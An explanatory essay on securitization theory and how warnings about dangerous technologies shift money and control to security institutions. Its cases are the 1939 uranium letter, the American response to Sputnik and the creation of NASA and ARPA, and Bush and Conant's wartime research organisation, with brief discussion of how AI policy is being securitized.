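# The securitization of technological risk and the empowerment of security institutions

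## What does it mean to treat a technology as a security issue?

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make possible a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb, and that Germany might already be interested. Roosevelt responded that autumn by appointing a small committee. By the end of 1942 the US Army was running a secret project to build the bomb, and Szilard had little say in what became of it.

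Scientists who tell a government that a technology endangers the nation may get *restraint*, meaning a decision not to develop a dangerous capability, or to slow, limit or give it up. Keeping the capability secret, or keeping it from rivals, does not by itself count as restraint. The government may instead give money and control to *security institutions*: armed forces, defence ministries, intelligence services, homeland-security agencies and weapons laboratories. These may then build the technology faster than anyone would have built it otherwise.

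Scholars of international relations study claims of this kind using the theory of *securitization*, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The word comes from banking, and according to Balzacq's *Securitization Theory* (2011), the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver brought it into international relations in 1989. Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Other scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School because it came out of a research institute in Copenhagen.

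### The Copenhagen School

In the 1980s many scholars wanted "security" to cover the environment, welfare and migration as well as military matters. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) objected that the word would lose its meaning if it covered everything desirable. He used the logic of war to distinguish security problems from other problems. A state that loses a war may cease to exist as a sovereign state, which would make every other question on its agenda moot. The state therefore puts the threat first and uses every means it has against it. Officials can apply the same logic to nonmilitary matters. When they call a development a security problem, they claim the same priority for it and the same freedom to use whatever means will stop it.

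Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde broke securitization down into parts that analysts can look for in any case. The *securitizing actor* is the person or body that makes the claim, such as Einstein and Szilard in 1939, though it is more often a head of government or a ministry. The actor says that there is an existential threat, meaning a threat to the survival of a *referent object*, which might be a state or the whole of humanity. The *audience* is whoever must accept the claim, such as a president, a legislature or the public. The actor wants *extraordinary measures* that normal politics would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency funds or bypassing ordinary procedure. In remarks published by Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Buzan called the combination of a big threat and a highly valued referent object a kind of formula that leads to the call for extreme measures.

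Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) places issues on a scale that starts with those that are not political at all. Ordinary political issues are further along, and people argue about them in public while governments deal with them under the usual rules. Securitization takes an issue out of ordinary politics by presenting it as too urgent for those rules.

Claiming that something is a security threat is only a *securitizing move*. It becomes securitization only if the audience accepts it. Wæver's example of a failed move is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades, communist leaders had responded to unwanted change by declaring it a danger to the system, and the rest of the elite had obeyed. By 1989, after years of economic failure, nobody at the centre wanted to demand obedience that way again, and the regimes collapsed from within.

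*Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) lists three "facilitating conditions" from the 1998 book that make a securitizing move more likely to work. The claim should follow the familiar form of a security argument, with a threat to survival and an urgent need to act. The speaker should have authority with the audience. The alleged threat should have features that make it easy to present as dangerous. In 1939 the authority came from Einstein's fame, since few people in Washington had heard of Szilard.

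### Is the threat real?

Copenhagen scholars leave this question aside for a reason that comes from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin, a British philosopher, pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe them. Someone who says "I promise" or "I bet you five pounds" makes a promise or a bet by saying the words. Such an utterance cannot be true or false, but it can fail, for instance if the wrong person says it or the circumstances are wrong. Stritzel explains that Austin therefore wrote of "felicity conditions" rather than truth conditions. Wæver treats a claim about national security in the same way, asking what it lets the speaker do. An audience can let a speaker do a great deal because of a claim that turns out to be wrong.

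Balzacq gives a political reason for treating the naming of a threat as a political act, which is that it makes those who name the threat answerable for doing so. If threats are seen as simply out there, the public can blame a leader only for failing to deal with one.

A threat that is treated as a security issue can still be real. Balzacq thinks the Copenhagen School went too far in treating threats as products of speech. He separates "institutional" threats, which exist only because people talk about them as threats, from "brute" threats, such as typhoons, which can wreck a community whatever anyone says. His example of an institutional threat is the Popish Plot of 1678, when a perjurer named Titus Oates persuaded much of Protestant England that Catholics were planning to murder King Charles II and massacre thousands. The plot did not exist, but the courts executed seven men for treason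 and Parliament barred Catholics from both its houses.

Treating a dangerous technology as a security issue tends to involve both physical facts and judgements about how to respond. Uranium could sustain a chain reaction however people described it, but some people had to argue that the right response was to build an American bomb in secret, and others had to accept that. Saying that someone has securitized a virus or a computer program therefore describes how they presented the danger and what they obtained by doing so. It doesn't imply that they made the danger up, and it leaves open whether they were right.

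### The Paris School

Another group of scholars, the Paris School, thinks that speeches are often the wrong place to look for how something becomes a security issue. Its leading figure, Didier Bigo, studies the people he calls insecurity professionals, such as police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. The school is named after the city, but *What is a PARIS Approach to (In)securitisation?*, by Bigo and McCluskey, has since turned the name into an acronym for Political Anthropological Research for International Sociology.

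Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) summarise his argument in *‘Securitization’ revisited*. The professionals form a *field*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for a social space whose members compete for position but share interests and a way of seeing problems. This field tends to absorb neighbouring ones. Its members came to treat migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one continuous security problem, and other ways of seeing migration, such as a matter of social inequality, became less influential. The professionals can do this partly because outsiders believe these professionals know more about the danger than anyone else. This is also why the field so often includes academics and other experts, whose presence gives its claims scientific authority.

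Balzacq concentrates on tools, by which he means the standing devices officials use to act on a threat. In *Securitization Theory* he argues that each tool brings its own procedures, requires its own skills and has its own rules about who takes part. A nuclear weapon is a tool because a state that acquires one changes its relations with every other state, whatever its leaders say about it. Databases are tools too. Balzacq studied the systems through which European Union agencies exchange information and found, as Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka report, that linking the databases turned some of the officials who used them into security professionals. Law can also be a tool. Tugba Basaran showed that governments often use ordinary legislation to set up waiting zones inside airports, although these zones look like a clear exception to normal rights.

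Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, sums up the difference as one between a logic of exception and a logic of routine. The labels are easy to overstate. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out that very few scholars fit neatly into one school, and that the Paris School is better seen as a neighbour of securitization theory than as a branch of it. Still, a researcher would use different archives depending on which school they followed.

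A Copenhagen analyst would read the uranium letter and ask what Einstein and Szilard said was in danger, why Roosevelt believed them, whom else he had to convince, and which rules he then felt free to break. A Paris analyst would spend more time on the files of the following years, looking for who sat on the committees, whose budget paid for the laboratories, who needed a clearance to enter them, and who could declassify documents. She might find officers and administrators extending their control over physicists through contracts and clearance forms that nobody defended in a speech, and she would want to know which of these practices continued after the war. Her evidence bears more directly on questions of money and control, but it is less useful for explaining why Roosevelt acted on the letter in the first place.

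### Risk, scale and the way back

Many warnings about technology use a *risk-based framing*, which presents a danger as a possible harm for governments to manage by precaution and regulation, without an enemy or an emergency. For example, a regulator who asks for safety tests on a new drug thinks the drug could hurt people, but does not claim that the nation's survival is at stake. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that such warnings follow their own logic. He defined a risk as a condition that makes harm possible, and the response to it as a lasting programme to make the referent object less vulnerable and easier to govern (quoted in Floyd, 2016, *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*).

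*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) sorts American statements about AI using a comparison of threat, risk and normal politics adapted from work by Mark Rhinard and colleagues. A simplified version of the comparison follows.

| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the issue | Direct harm to the survival of something they value | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something that governments can measure, adjust and manage |
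| What they ask for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The greatest benefit, through trade-offs with other goods |
| What they can justify | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions, including safety margins | Compromise |

Scholars disagree about the middle column. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count risk talk as a milder kind of securitization, while Corry keeps it separate. Floyd rejects the split between security and risk altogether, because officials who take no emergency steps may still regard their work as security policy, and she sees no reason for scholars to overrule them. The distinction is worth keeping because demands for safety margins and demands for secrecy tend to benefit different agencies. But a speaker's vocabulary alone will not show which demand they are making. In *Politics for the day after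 tomorrow*, Methmann and Rothe (2012) found that the apocalyptic images that pervade debates on climate change rarely led to exceptional measures and mostly helped to advance ordinary risk management.

Securitizations differ in scale as well as tone. In *national securitization*, the state is the referent object and the threat is usually a rival. In 1995 Wæver thought that only this kind had a real tradition behind it and that "international security" had no clear meaning. By 2009 he and Buzan also recognized *macrosecuritization*, which takes place on a scale above the state and groups many smaller security issues under one threat, as the Cold War did. In *humanity securitization*, the referent object is all of humanity. The political scientist Nathan Sears argues that rivalry between great powers usually causes this form to fail.

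One technology can support either kind of claim. A biologist who warns that an engineered virus could kill people everywhere makes humanity the referent object. If she warns that a hostile state will have the virus first, the referent object is her own country. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that both kinds of claim can coexist, but that competition between states can undermine the cooperation that a global danger calls for. The claims can lead to opposite policies, because fear of the virus is a reason for everyone to stop work on it, while fear of the rival can be a reason to start.

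An issue can also be *desecuritized*, or moved out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. Wæver's main example is the détente of the 1970s, when West German governments tried to make the communist regimes feel secure enough to stop treating every contact with the West as a danger. He summed up the aim as "less security, more politics", and he suspected that desecuritizing issues would usually do more good than securitizing more of them.

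Wæver applied the same thinking to the environment. Activists liked the phrase "environmental security" because it conveyed urgency. Wæver quoted Richard Moss's warning that governments facing organized violence from outside hand powers to military and intelligence institutions, and that such centralized state responses are poorly suited to most environmental problems. Buzan preferred to treat the environment as part of economic policy, where producers, consumers and tax collectors would have to account for environmental costs. Wæver and Buzan both accepted that the security label attracts attention, but they doubted that it would bring in the right institutions to help.

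### Objections to the theory

Critics have complained most about the concept of the audience. Securitization depends on the audience's acceptance, yet the 1998 book gives no way to identify the audience or tell when it has accepted an argument, except that the argument must gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate. Wæver has conceded that the concept needs a better definition. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka review several repairs. Mark Salter divides the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. Paul Roe distinguishes moral support from formal support, and uses the Iraq war to show that a government can have one without the other. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, and British troops joined the invasion. This suggests looking for the audience whose agreement empowers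 somebody to act, which Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka call the "enabling audience".

That repair works quite well for the history of technology. The audience for the uranium letter was Roosevelt and could not have been the public, which knew nothing about it. The repair works less well for macrosecuritization, where Buzan and Wæver admit that the audience may be impossible to identify.

It is harder to say when securitization has succeeded, and Floyd shows that the 1998 book is inconsistent on this point. In one place the book defines securitization by three components: an existential threat, emergency action and the breaking of rules. Elsewhere it requires only that the argument has made an emergency measure legitimate, even if nobody has adopted one. On the looser definition, uranium became a security issue in the autumn of 1939, when Roosevelt appointed his committee. On the stricter one,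 it may not have become a security issue until 1942, when the Army took over.

It is also unclear what counts as extraordinary in a democracy, where governments seldom suspend the law and more often pass a new one. Floyd would count new laws or emergency powers that are permissible only because of the threat, and the use of existing security agencies on problems they have not handled before. This new use of existing agencies is easy to overlook and matters a good deal for technology.

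Her own solution is a less demanding definition of success. Securitization succeeds, she proposes, when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, the same person or someone acting on their instructions then changes their behaviour, and they justify the change by reference to that threat. It can succeed in this sense even if nobody averts the danger. She drops the requirements for an audience and an existential threat. If security is what practitioners make of it, as the Copenhagen School maintains, then scholars have no grounds for telling practitioners that their security policy was not dramatic enough to count.

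Wæver had already asked Jef Huysmans, another critic who wanted a similar loosening, how an observer can recognize security if the exceptional form of the claim does not define it. The objection has some force. On Floyd's test, a defence ministry that buys office chairs and mentions terrorism in the paperwork has carried out a successful securitization. But her test has one large practical advantage. Unlike resonance, a change of behaviour and a stated reason for it both leave records. Anyone following money and control will probably use something like her criterion to find cases, and then ask separately how far each one departed from normal politics.

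Critics also complain that the theory puts too much weight on speech. Stritzel argues that Wæver and Buzan never decided whether an utterance makes something a security issue by itself, in which case the audience hardly matters, or whether speaker and audience negotiate a shared view over time, in which case the words are only one factor. Stritzel also asks what acceptance could mean when the speaker is a dictator. Lene Hansen makes the related point that some people, such as women at risk of honour killings, cannot safely speak of the threats they face, which leaves no speech to analyse.

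Balzacq uses the case of Titus Oates to show how much the success of a security claim depends on its setting. Many Londoners still blamed Catholics for the fire of 1666, the king's brother and heir was a Catholic, and Catholic France had just invaded the Netherlands. If Oates had told his story of a Catholic plot in a calmer decade, he might have convinced no one.

Defenders can answer that the facilitating conditions already include the speaker's position and the history of the threat, although Stritzel replies that these conditions are hard to reconcile with the idea that words have force of their own. Juha Vuori has tried to take context seriously while keeping the focus on speech, partly because this focus keeps those who invoke security responsible for doing so. His concern is reasonable, because if routines and circumstances explain everything, it becomes hard to hold anyone accountable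 for a false alarm or credit anyone for a true one.

The evidence is also biased, because scholars have mostly studied securitizations that succeeded, as Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka observe. The temptation to study successes is strong with technology, since a warning that produced a bomb project or a new agency leaves many records, while one that an official read and filed away may leave a single letter. A researcher who starts from the agencies will find a warning behind many of them, but will learn very little about how often a warning leads to an agency.

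## How could a warning move money and control to security institutions?

Writers who worry about securitization often warn that it hands problems to soldiers and spies. They say less about how this happens, but their arguments fit together into an explanation with six steps:

1. Someone persuades the government that a danger threatens the nation.
2. Officials look for a body with a mandate, a budget and cleared staff, and give it the problem.
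3. That body works in secret, which limits who can take part.
4. It concludes that defending against the danger means studying it closely or building it.
5. The new programme gains staff, contractors and legislators who defend it.
6. The people who gave the warning lose their say.

If each step had, for example, an 80 percent chance of happening once the previous one had, the whole sequence would finish only about a quarter of the time. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they surely differ between a virus and a bomb, so it helps to know what each step depends on.

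### Where the steps can fail

**Naming a threat to the nation.** The warner has to convince someone with power that the danger threatens the state, not only people's health or income. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article on American AI policy, describes how a successful warning turns a choice with several legitimate answers into a yes-or-no question about national survival. Such warnings often fail, or succeed less than scholars assume. Simon Rushton, for example, doubts the common view among scholars that HIV/AIDS became a security issue when the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1308 in 2000, because security never became the main way UN bodies discussed the disease.

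When a warning calls for action, governments may turn to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which have legal authority to defend the country, large budgets, and staff officially cleared to see secret material. The Transnational Institute, a campaigning research group, says in a primer on climate security that the military is one of the few institutions that plan for the long term and examine worst cases. That makes the military a convenient choice even for problems it has no special skill in solving.

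Environmental damage is a good example because weapons can't stop it. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991, the political scientist Daniel Deudney reported that Congress had adopted a $200 million proposal from Sam Nunn, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research. The Clinton administration later opened an "Environmental Security" office in the Defense Department and an environmental directorate at the National Security Council, according to the Wilson Center. Like Wæver and Buzan, Deudney thought security institutions were the wrong ones for the job, because protecting the environment means changing how nearly everyone farms, builds houses and treats waste.

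*Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* describes a similar trade-off in health. Describing AIDS as a security threat can bring attention and resources to the fight against it, but it also pushes the response toward military and intelligence organizations with the power to override patients' civil liberties.

Officials may not need a security institution if a capable civilian agency already exists, or if private firms are doing the work with their own money. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, argued in 2025 that private money was a barrier to a government takeover of American AI. Investors were already paying for the technology, so the government had less to gain by stepping in than it had with nuclear weapons, which might never have existed without public money.

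**Working in secret.** A security agency will probably classify some of its work, and people without clearances then cannot check its claims. Leicht points out that the government can dismiss outside experts by saying they know nothing about the real, secret capabilities. In a 2026 essay, *Locked Down*, he adds that secrecy reinforces itself. Intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and secure facilities to deal with the problem, and outsiders cannot show otherwise. This works only if the important knowledge can be hidden. Officials cannot classify what foreign scientists have already published, and they may not want secrecy if they need those scientists' help.

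A warning about a weapon can lead a security agency to build it. The agency needs to know what the weapon can do, and the surest way to find out may be to make one. Deterrence gives it another reason, because a government that threatens to retaliate in kind needs the weapon itself. But this depends heavily on the threat. A government can prepare for an earthquake without causing one. Gas falls in between, since an army can issue masks without owning gas weapons but needs some gas to test them. Building is also more likely when there is an enemy whose programme the agency wants to match. Pollution offers no such rival because, as Deudney remarked, the enemy is "we" and not "they".

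**Gaining defenders.** Leicht thinks securitization is irreversible, or nearly so. Once some information is secret, some companies have defence contracts that keep competitors out, and the Pentagon has another budget item, the people who benefit have reasons to resist a return to normal. Legislators with a laboratory in their district also have jobs to protect. Deudney was more sceptical about how long emergencies last. He thought the public soon tires of a crisis and that crash programmes are often bad ones, citing the "white elephants" of the 1970s energy crisis, such as its synthetic-fuels programme. These views are compatible, because a programme can survive the loss of public interest, though probably only if it hires people and signs contracts while the public is still alarmed.

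People who warn about a technology have the most influence at the start, when officials depend on them to explain the danger. Their influence will tend to fall once an agency has its own experts, and to fall faster if the warners lack security clearances or object to what the agency is building. They can keep some influence if the government still needs something from them, such as rare skills or the goodwill of their colleagues.

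### Five questions for every case

A history which reports that "the military took over" a technology may be describing several different things. Five questions help to separate them:

1. **Who pays?** This means whose budget the money comes from, and whether it is new money or money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.
2. **Who decides?** Someone chooses the projects, appoints the director and has the power to stop the work.
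3. **Who may know?** Officials decide what to classify, who gets a clearance and what researchers can publish.
4. **What is built?** The answer may be weapons, defences, civilian products or only reports.
5. **What is forbidden, and to whom?** A ban may bind the country's own programme or only its rivals.

Money and control do not always go to the same place. In December 1957 one of President Eisenhower's advisers suggested that the Defense Department might pay the National Research Council, a civilian body, to sponsor space projects in universities and industrial laboratories. Civilians would have chosen the research and the military would have funded it. Control can also move without money, as it does with AI chips. The Loop's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* argues that American export controls let the state set limits on AI companies it does not own.

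Neither kind of arrangement implies restraint. Export controls can slow a rival while companies at home build as fast as they like. A civilian committee can order a bomb built, and a general can cancel one, so civilian control doesn't guarantee restraint either.

Security institutions may also influence what is allowed in places they neither fund nor run, which a budget would not show. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) gives the example of the Defense Department's safety-engineering standards, which define how much risk is acceptable in a military system. Such standards can set precedents for civilian systems, and vice versa.

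### The American response to Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and a second in November. In *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, Van Atta considers the first a fairly minor technical achievement in retrospect, but one with a massive psychological and political impact. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might also carry a warhead to the United States. In November, Eisenhower told the country that "we could fall behind", according to *Time* magazine.

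Senator Lyndon Johnson held hearings on the missile programme. According to NASA's history of its origins, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, testified that the Pentagon had not accelerated its rocket programmes since Sputnik because it had no need to. Johnson took this as complacency.

The Defense Department was the obvious home for a space programme because it had the rockets and the test sites. By the end of December it had committed itself to a programme without deciding what the programme would do. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had just become Eisenhower's science adviser. In his *Memorandum on Organizational Alternatives for Space Research and Development* (1957), he called it "entirely feasible" for the department to be the main sponsor of all space research, military or not. But he reported that many scientists objected because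 they feared that the military would limit research to its own narrow aims and that the rest of the world would see American space science as military.

On 7 February 1958 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* lists ARPA's first tasks as space technology, missile defence and solid propellants.

Meanwhile a panel of science advisers was considering who should run the wider space programme. S. Paul Johnston, who worked for the panel, described the issue as "exploration" versus "control", and regarded control as a military function. He compared four candidates: a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ARPA, and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian body that had researched flight for four decades. ARPA could have taken the job with the least new legislation. When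 Johnston wrote his *Preliminary Observations on the Organization for the Exploitation of Outer Space* (1958), several bills before Congress would have put the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission in charge of space.

Eisenhower chose NACA on 5 March. According to the record of the meeting by his aide A. J. Goodpaster (1958), in *Eisenhower and Advisers Plan a Civilian Space Agency*, the group rejected both an all-Defense programme and a single combined one. Congress passed the necessary law in July, and NACA became the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) on 1 October.

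Congress funded both ARPA and NASA, the new civilian agency. In an April 1958 memorandum in *Eisenhower Administration Plans NASA's Creation*, Robert Piland (1958) reviewed more than $500 million of ARPA programmes, some of which might move to NASA. Budget officials expected to give NASA about $250 million, plus whatever the Defense Department transferred. NASA opened with about $340 million and 8,240 staff, 8,000 of them from NACA. ARPA therefore gave up part of what it had just gained, and NASA grew mainly out of an older civilian organization.

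The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 put a civilian agency in charge of American space activities, except those primarily associated with weapons, military operations or defence. The president would decide which activities fell under the exception. A liaison committee with equal numbers from NASA and the armed forces was supposed to keep each side informed, and either side could take a dispute to the president. The boundary remained hard to draw. Piland's memorandum records disagreement over human spaceflight, which could serve both civilian and military purposes. In a later *Special Message to the Congress*, Eisenhower proposed that the president should assign the development of each new launch vehicle to NASA or the Defense Department, whatever its intended use.

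The law required NASA to share information about its work as widely as practicable, and to let the public inspect what it learned unless the information was classified or protected by another law. This was more open than the alternative, ARPA, where Johnston had warned that security restrictions would be difficult to avoid and might hamper work with foreign scientists. But NASA's administrator could still order security investigations of employees and contractors, and had to refer cases of doubtful loyalty to the FBI.

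The ARPA programmes that Piland reviewed included research on stopping ballistic missiles, reconnaissance satellites, lunar probes and large rocket engines. Much of NASA's early work had military origins. SpaceNews quotes a 1975 study which found that virtually all of NASA's programme for the 1960s was "on paper in ARPA" by the summer and autumn of 1958. ARPA began the TIROS weather satellite programme that year and transferred it to NASA in 1959. According to DARPA's timeline, ARPA also transferred a launch-vehicle programme under the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun to NASA.

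They forbade almost nothing. The Space Act declares that activities in space "should be devoted to peaceful purposes", but its next paragraph leaves weapons to the Defense Department. Eisenhower did resist a race to the moon, but because of the expense. He said he would rather have a good Redstone, an Army missile, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon".

The alarm thus led to more building and no real restraint, but security institutions did not get all the control. Scientists also gained influence when the administration moved their advisory committee from a defence office to the White House in December 1957. The committee's members soon favoured building the new agency around NACA.

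Eisenhower wanted scientists' cooperation. His *Special Message to the Congress Relative to Space Science and Exploration* (1958) argued for a civilian space agency partly because it was important to have "the fullest cooperation of the scientific community at home and abroad". Sputnik is only a partial test of what happens to scientists who give warnings, though, because politicians and journalists raised much of the alarm.

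### Would it have happened anyway?

A warning may come before a new programme without causing it. A government under attack will turn to its armed forces whatever scientists have told it. This is a serious problem for studies of the atomic bomb project, which the Army took over after Pearl Harbor, and of biodefense, which expanded after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters.

Armed forces also seek out useful technologies without being prompted by scientists' warnings. By December 1957 the Air Force was already developing a reconnaissance satellite. In 1955 the government had given its scientific satellite a low priority, partly to protect the missile programmes. The military would have gone into space without Sputnik, though perhaps more slowly. In *Locked Down*, Leicht similarly argues that states have repeatedly absorbed powerful technologies, that the dangers of AI are real,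 and that state control will follow.

Sometimes the warning may come from the institutions that stand to gain. *Time* reported in early 1958 that the armed services had "seized the moment" to promote their pet projects. In such cases the warning could be a result of an institution's power as much as a cause of it.

These explanations can all be partly true. A war might lead a government to spend more, while security arguments determine which department receives the money. Asking what a warning added is therefore more useful than asking whether it was the sole cause, and three kinds of evidence can help.

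If budgets and secrecy rules changed before anyone gave a warning, military usefulness is the better explanation. The warning probably mattered if they changed after it but before an attack, and probably mattered much less if nothing changed until the attack. Sputnik is a difficult case because the event and the alarm came at almost the same time. Quarles's testimony implies that the satellite alone had not made the Pentagon speed up its rockets, but he was defending his department against a hostile senator, so his testimony is limited evidence.

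Officials usually consider several ways to organize a programme, and their reasons for rejecting some of them can show whether a security argument affected the choice. The argument had an effect if they turned down a workable civilian design because the nation was in danger, but it may have had none if they did so because only the Army could build the factories. In 1958 Eisenhower rejected a military design for the space programme, though his own science adviser had called it feasible. This is good evidence that neither military usefulness nor the alarm at the time forced him to put all of space under the Defense Department. Studying rejected designs misses any that people never proposed because they expected a refusal.

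For comparison, a researcher can look for technologies that were just as useful but that nobody presented as a matter of survival. Leicht suggests phones, computers and the internet, which private companies mostly provide. The internet fits less well than he implies, because the Defense Department's research agency helped develop it. But it does show that a defence agency can fund a technology early on without controlling it later.

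Environmental damage in the early 1990s is close to the opposite case, because people presented it as a security threat when there was no attack and little of military value to build. Nunn's $200 million and the new Pentagon office suggest that security language can move some money and authority by itself. But the sum was small by Pentagon standards, and the military did not take over environmental policy. Larger transfers probably also require a war or a useful weapon.

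## How did Bush and Conant organise wartime research, and who controlled the atomic bomb project?

The American government received two more warnings between Einstein's letter and the Army's atomic bomb project, and it did much more in response to them than to the letter. These warnings came from other people with other aims, and popular accounts often omit them.

Einstein and Szilard warned in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush, the chemist James Conant and two colleagues told Roosevelt that the American armed forces were technically unprepared for a war they would probably have to fight. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a uranium bomb would work.

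### Three warnings

In his *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein suggested only that Roosevelt pick someone he trusted, perhaps working unofficially, to stay in touch with the physicists, look after the supply of uranium ore, and help raise money from private donors for experiments that universities were paying for out of their own budgets. He thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, and described one being carried into a port by boat and exploded there. His evidence about Germany was thin. The Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines they had seized, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

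Szilard and two other refugees from Hungary, the physicists Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, thought they had a duty to tell Americans that Germany might win a race for the bomb, according to the Department of Energy. Roosevelt was busy with events in Europe and took more than two months to see Alexander Sachs, the economist who brought him the letter. The department's *Manhattan Project* (2010) states that Roosevelt approved uranium research because he believed the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have such a weapon.

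Roosevelt had accepted the argument, but very little followed. His new Advisory Committee on Uranium met on 21 October 1939 under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. According to the government's 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Szilard, Teller and Wigner attended, and the committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. Its first grant, early in 1940, was about $6,000.

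Bush was far better connected than Szilard. He was president of the Carnegie Institution, a private research body with offices near the White House, and he chaired NACA, the civilian aviation agency that later became NASA. Conant, the president of Harvard, had worked on poison gas for the Army in the First World War. Their allies were Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences. As Germany overran France, the four men concluded that the United States might soon be fighting without modern weapons. On 12 June 1940 Bush showed Roosevelt a one-page plan for a committee to organize military research. Roosevelt approved it after ten minutes, according to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Research Committee*.

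Bush and Conant wanted to mobilize research for the war. Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help to win the war, and he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought it was more likely to be ready in time. The two men took up international control of the bomb only in 1944, when the work was well advanced, so their case can't show a plea for restraint going wrong. It is better evidence of who gains control when scientists ask a government to arm.

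The British report came from a group code-named MAUD, which built on calculations by two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. The Nuclear Museum's *MAUD report* quotes the group as having begun with "more skepticism than belief", but its members concluded that an effective bomb was possible. They proposed separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, by passing uranium through barriers as a gas. The Department of Energy thinks the report had influence because Bush, Conant and Roosevelt all respected its authors. A draft reached Bush in July 1941, days after an American review had disappointed him, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

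The report's finding about physics turned an existing fear of Germany into an argument for building the bomb first. Conant had doubted that uranium was worth the effort, but in September 1941, after colleagues described a definite weapon to him, he replied, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first." The Nuclear Museum also quotes him as saying that nothing would come of the work unless they put everything they had into it.

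### A civilian agency for making weapons

The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) began work in July 1940 with eight members and no other staff. Bush was chairman, and the other members were Conant, Compton, Jewett, the physicist Richard Tolman, the commissioner of patents, and one officer each from the Army and Navy. Roosevelt avoided the need for a new law by making the committee part of the Council of National Defense, a dormant First World War body made up of cabinet secretaries. Owens (1994), in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, explains that this was a quick way to give the committee power to sign contracts and easy access to presidential funds. The NDRC could also start projects without waiting for the Army or Navy to ask.

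Critics called this an "end run", complaining that a small group had bypassed the usual procedures and taken control of weapons research and the money for it. "That, in fact, is exactly what it was," Bush wrote in his memoirs. He thought the normal channels would have been too slow and might have reduced the scientists' independence. In securitization theory, bypassing those channels was an extraordinary measure, and Bush had to convince only one man that it was justified.

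The NDRC could pay for research but had little power to turn a prototype into something a factory could make, and it did no medical work. In June 1941 Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) by executive order, citing the unlimited national emergency he had declared a month earlier. Bush became its director and answered to the president, and Congress now funded the work. Conant took over the NDRC, which became part of OSRD and advised Bush on contracts, while a new medical committee worked on malaria, penicillin and wounds.

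Bush's access to Roosevelt also gave him power over other officials. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, writing on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Bush would get Roosevelt to approve an idea and then present it as the president's own, because people who felt free to disagree with Bush could not really disagree with Roosevelt. Bush did this when he wanted the government to own the patents on atomic research.

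OSRD left the research to universities and companies. A project often began in one of its specialist sections, where civilian scientists met officers who knew the problem in the field. The section drafted a plan and suggested contractors, the NDRC voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. Contractors usually started work on the basis of a letter, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contract described the problem in general terms, left the method to the researchers and required a final report. Bush told Senator Harley Kilgore in 1945 that a research contractor earned his pay by applying his skill to the problem, whether or not he solved it.

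According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat 2022), OSRD's budget grew from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. By mid-1946 it had spent over $536 million on research and development through more than 2,500 contracts. At its peak it had a total of 1,500 personnel, of whom only 850 were full-time paid employees. The ten largest university contractors received 61.5 percent of the money, and MIT alone received 23.1 percent, nearly all of it for radar. The ten largest companies together received 12.5 percent. Carnegie Science reports an estimate that more than two-thirds of the country's physicists were working under Bush at one point.

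Universities and the scientists who ran OSRD therefore gained the most from the warning of 1940. Funding began to grow before the United States was at war. Owens found that the estimate for the 1942 fiscal year rose from $11 million in April 1941 to almost $26 million that August. The fall of France might have persuaded Roosevelt to spend more on weapons research without Bush's advice, but it does not explain why civilians directed the research. The Army and Navy had their own laboratories, and the Naval Research Laboratory saw the NDRC as a competitor.

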